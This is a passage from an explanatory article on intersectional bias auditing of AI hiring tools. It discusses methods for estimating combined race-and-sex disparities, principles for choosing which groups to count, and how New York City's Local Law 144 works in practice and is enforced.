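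At the second firm, this gives 0.84 × 0.82, or 0.69, but the true ratio is 0.36. The method fails because neither condition holds. Women are 25% of Black applicants but 37.5% of white applicants, and 11% of Black hires but 35% of white hires. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data will almost never meet both conditions.

They therefore also derive limits that allow for some connection between the attributes. Measuring that connection still requires knowing each person's full combination of attributes, but it takes much less data than estimating every group's rate. On US census records with eight protected attributes, multiplying the separate gaps came reasonably close to the true worst gap on average, but the guaranteed limits were too loose to be much use.

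The guarantee also covers only a chosen share of comparisons between people, such as 90%. At the second firm, comparisons involving Black women are slightly under 10% of the total, so the guarantee could leave them all out.

Their most practical suggestion is to combine attributes wherever the data allow and use the approximation only for the rest. For example, an employer could count race and sex together, then estimate the added effect of disability. This avoids the assumption that matters most for Black women, that the effects of race and sex can be estimated separately.

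### Which groups should count?

With enough data, an auditor could keep dividing applicants into smaller groups indefinitely. But if every set of people counts as a group, then, as Kearns and colleagues noted, any imperfect algorithm is unfair to the people it misjudges. Every employer that rejects anyone is also unfair, because the people it rejected, such as the second firm's 795, form a group with a hiring rate of zero. Judge Wangelin's "Pandora's box" was a legal version of this worry, and any reply to it needs a principle that limits which groups count.

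The table applies five possible principles to four groups.

| Principle | Native American women | White men | People born on a Tuesday | Everyone the firm rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large enough group | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attributes listed in law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Social salience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| History of subordination | Yes | No | No | No |

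Kearns and colleagues require the rules that define groups to be simple enough that they cannot pick out every possible set of people. The VC dimension measures the rules' flexibility as the size of the largest set of people they can divide in every possible way. If it is small compared with the amount of data, a rule that only by luck seems to identify mistreated people will usually fail on new data.

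This answers the statistical part of the objection well. With yes-or-no attributes, the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though each new attribute doubles the number of full combinations. But the result concerns gaps weighted by group size, so it doesn't make a tiny group's own hiring rate reliable. Simplicity also doesn't determine which groups matter morally, since "born on a Tuesday" is a simpler description than "Black women".

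An auditor can use group size to judge which rates are reliable, but a person's claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many similar people applied. Group size also depends partly on the employer, because a firm that discourages Black women from applying could make their group too small for its rates to be reliable.

A list in a statute is more predictable and gives employers notice of what they must check. But employers can't tell from the list alone how many attributes to combine. Politics also affects which attributes are listed. New York City's audit law covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces these omissions partly to industry lobbying.

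A group is socially salient if people's perceptions of who belongs to it affect how they treat each other in many parts of life. This explains why race matters more than sharing a birthday, which has no such effect. Salient groups can also differ between countries. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in housing and French people of North African descent in employment, two groups that an American list would miss. But an algorithm can disadvantage people whom nobody thinks of as a group, such as applicants who used an unusual file format. And if the theory of intersectional invisibility is right, low salience can be part of the harm to Black women.

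The strongest reason to look at Black women first is their history of subordination, including exclusion by employers such as General Motors. But history is a poor test of who may complain, because Title VII also protects white men, and Black men did worst in several of the AI audits. History also doesn't settle where to stop dividing groups, since disabled Black women have a history of exclusion too.

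Different principles suit different purposes. The law's list can determine who may sue, and one woman's claim about one decision doesn't require her group to be large. History and salience can determine which groups an employer checks every year. An auditor can use a computer search to look for other groups with simple definitions, as long as the auditor confirms the results on new data. Group size should affect how confident the auditor is and whether to combine several years of records, but not whether the group gets counted. Most large employers, then, should routinely check race and sex together, but they would usually learn very little from checking race, sex, religion and disability together.

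### New York City's audit law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies several of these principles. An employer may not use a covered hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for 2 sexes, 7 racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Enforcement began in July 2023.

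The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.36 for Black women and keep using the tool, though it might face a suit under other laws.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The exception would not apply to Black women in the pool of 1,000, since they are 5% of applicants.

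But the reliability of a group's ratio depends mainly on how many people are in the group, not on their share of the pool. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people, even though that is plenty for a good estimate. One of the city's examples has only 168 applicants, so a group of four is above 2%. Two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women scored above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.67. With one more, the ratio would have been 1.00. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share, and a confidence interval beside each ratio would be better still. Because the summary must include the counts, readers can calculate the intervals themselves.

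Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

That does not mean half of these tools discriminate. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if 4% of all ratios were low and the low ones were spread randomly across audits, more than half of full audits would contain at least one. With so many small groups, a single low ratio does not prove there is a problem, but it is a reason to check the counts.

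Missing data are a bigger difficulty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues tested what would happen if all of these applicants belonged to one group and the tool had rejected or selected all of them. If the second firm had 100 more applicants of unknown race and sex, Black women's selection rate could be anywhere from 3% (4 of 150) to 69% (104 of 150). By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants with missing data resembled the known applicants in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

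The rule allows audits to use invented test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase it doesn't define. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, and at least one used applicant scores from a random number generator. Employers can also rely on records pooled from several companies, so an audit may include very little data from the employer that publishes it.

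It is hard to know how many employers break the law. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

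New York City has done little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts the bias audits the law requires and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

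The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it as part of a wider move to regulate AI in employment. In October, the City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its testimony that the package could add to regulatory confusion (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

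The city's rule defines its groups as the categories that employers must report on the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the form is abolished, employers could argue that the rule no longer requires them to count any group, and the city would probably have to write its own list.
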